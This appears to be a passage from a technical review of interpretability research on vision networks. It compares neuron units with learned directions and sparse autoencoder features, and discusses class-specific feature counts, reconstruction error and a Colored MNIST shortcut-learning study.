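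This comparison favours directions because ten of them approximate the whole layer. Removing the strongest can take away a large part of the activations, while a single unit may be only one of several hundred or more. A fairer test would remove a group of units with the same total activation. The 2026 revision instead multiplies the activation by the gradient of the class score, which estimates its influence without removing anything. With this measure, units and directions did not differ significantly on ResNet50 and differed only slightly on VGG16. The evidence that directions are easier to recognise is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the network depends on them more.

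The revision also measured how closely the directions align with units. For a direction v in a layer of p units, the score is

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert v\rVert_1/\lVert v\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1},$$

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and ‖v‖₂ is the length of v. The score is 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). It averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 units, a direction spread evenly over about 195 units would score 0.40, and one spread over about 166 would score 0.45. The learned directions are thus far from single units in both networks, and slightly farther in ResNet50. ResNet50 was the more interpretable of the two when participants saw directions, an advantage that the comparison of single units had hidden.

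Neither version tested how few directions are enough to preserve a prediction.

### Counting directions with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are now the most common tool for finding directions. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions, usually without class labels. In one common version,

$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(f - b))\big), \qquad \hat f = W_{\text{dec}}\,\hat z + b .$$

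The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, ReLU sets negative strengths to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training makes f̂ as close as possible to f.

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports the closest equivalent to the masking experiments on units. It uses CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions. For each class, the experiment keeps the 1, 5, 10 or 50 directions, out of 49,152, that are active most often in the training images and masks the rest. CLIP classified images from the remaining directions much more accurately with a new SAE design than with two standard ones. How many directions suffice therefore depends on the SAE, even when the network is the same.

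These masks may have the same two weaknesses as the feature rankings for ImageNet and MNIST. They can include directions that are active for every class, and if each test image receives the mask for its true class, the mask contains information about the correct label.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids the second problem by testing one class at a time against all the rest. It uses 50 training images to select the 1 or 5 most discriminative directions for a class, then measures how well they separate it from the others, much as Agrawal and colleagues did with AlexNet's filters. The datasets include ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes. Describing a whole activation vector takes about 32, 64 or 128 directions, depending on the size of the learned set, so detecting a class can take far fewer.

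*AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of directions for a classifier and compares it with a linear readout that may use every available direction. For text, it also rejects any direction too similar to one already in the set. Without such a step, near-copies of one direction could inflate the count.

In a vision transformer, a few active directions per patch can also add up to many per image, so K for one patch is a poor estimate of K for the image. *CFM* (2026) trains an L1-penalised classifier on SAE directions from a model based on CLIP. The SAE activates about 12 directions per patch, but an image has 196 patches, so a single image could activate up to 2,352 different directions. The classifier uses each direction's average and maximum strength across the patches.

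Some SAE directions seem to belong to particular classes. *SALVE* (2025) found strongly class-specific directions in ResNet-18 and in the transformer ViT-B/16, including some for churches and English springer spaniels. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that unrelated classes shared almost no directions, while similar classes shared more, with an overlap of about 0.38 for bowls and plates and 0.39 for beavers and squirrels. These results look more like a code of small groups, each dedicated to a class, than any of the unit counts do, although the groups for similar classes overlap.

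### Reconstruction error and other objections

An SAE never rebuilds the activations f exactly, so f = f̂ + e, where f̂ is the reconstruction and e is the error. If an experimenter discards e, the prediction may change before they mask any direction. If they keep e, it becomes an extra feature that the count omits, and it may carry information about the class. A fair test would report the accuracy with f̂ alone and with e alone.

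The error can have little effect on accuracy, which fell by only 0.12% in the pruning experiment when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the transformer's activations. But fewer active directions generally mean a worse reconstruction, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) confirms this trade-off for vision. In its tests on unfamiliar kinds of images, an SAE on a ResNet did worse than the baseline.

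A second objection is that the directions may reflect the SAE as much as the network. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows that different types of SAE find different concepts in the same activations of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Larger SAEs can also split one direction into several narrower ones, which may raise the count for a class. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Even when an SAE scores well on those tests, a small count therefore needs a comparison with random directions, as it does for units.

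The sparse model may also be only approximately true. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) learned 32,000 directions from DINOv2 and found signs that part of the representation is dense and that concepts occupy bounded regions rather than straight lines. It also found that classification uses "Elsewhere" directions, which are active everywhere in a picture except on the target object. A sufficient direction for "rabbit" could therefore respond to the grass around the rabbit, and masking the grass might remove that response even though the rabbit is still visible.

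### Three units for the digit and one for the colour

Units can still look like a good basis in small networks with simple tasks. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, searched an MNIST network for groups of units that jointly affect the output. They coded each unit as +1 or −1 and measured how strongly the product of a group's values was related to the output. In an exclusive-or circuit, for example, the product predicts the answer although no single unit does. With more dropout in training, the groups became smaller and more of the other units duplicated them. Training can therefore make a code both less distributed over units and more redundant.

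An even smaller count comes from *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026). The paper uses Colored MNIST, where the network must separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training data, 90% of the lower digits are red and 90% of the higher ones are green, so colour is a shortcut, an easy cue that is usually right but has nothing to do with the task.

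After training the network, Li and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer twice with an L1 penalty, once to classify the digit group and once to classify the colour. These readouts used only 4 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer, with units 1, 10 and 27 used for the digit group and unit 14 for the colour. They conclude that different units represent different properties when there are far fewer task-relevant properties than hidden units.

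The theory assumes that the neurons of the entire network divide into two separate sets, one for the digit and one for the shortcut, but the experiment examines only the last hidden layer. Some of the 28 unused units may carry the same information as the four that the L1 penalty kept.

The digit units may still carry information about colour even though the weights are separated. A unit that identified the digit group perfectly would also predict the colour correctly in 90% of the training images, because the two are correlated. Comparing each unit's activation for red and green images of the same digit would show whether the unit responds to colour itself.

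The condition is plausible, since a layer of 32 units has no need for superposition to represent two properties. But spare units alone do not produce a localised code. In the four-unit example, a single signal could spread over all four units even though it needed only one. Something else must align the properties with units, such as the rule that sets negative activations to zero. Li and colleagues tested one network with two properties, so it is unknown how many properties 32 units could hold before they stop being separate. Adding more colours, shapes and backgrounds while keeping the layer at 32 units would test the condition. Rotating the layer before retraining the readouts would show how much the small count depends on using units as the basis.
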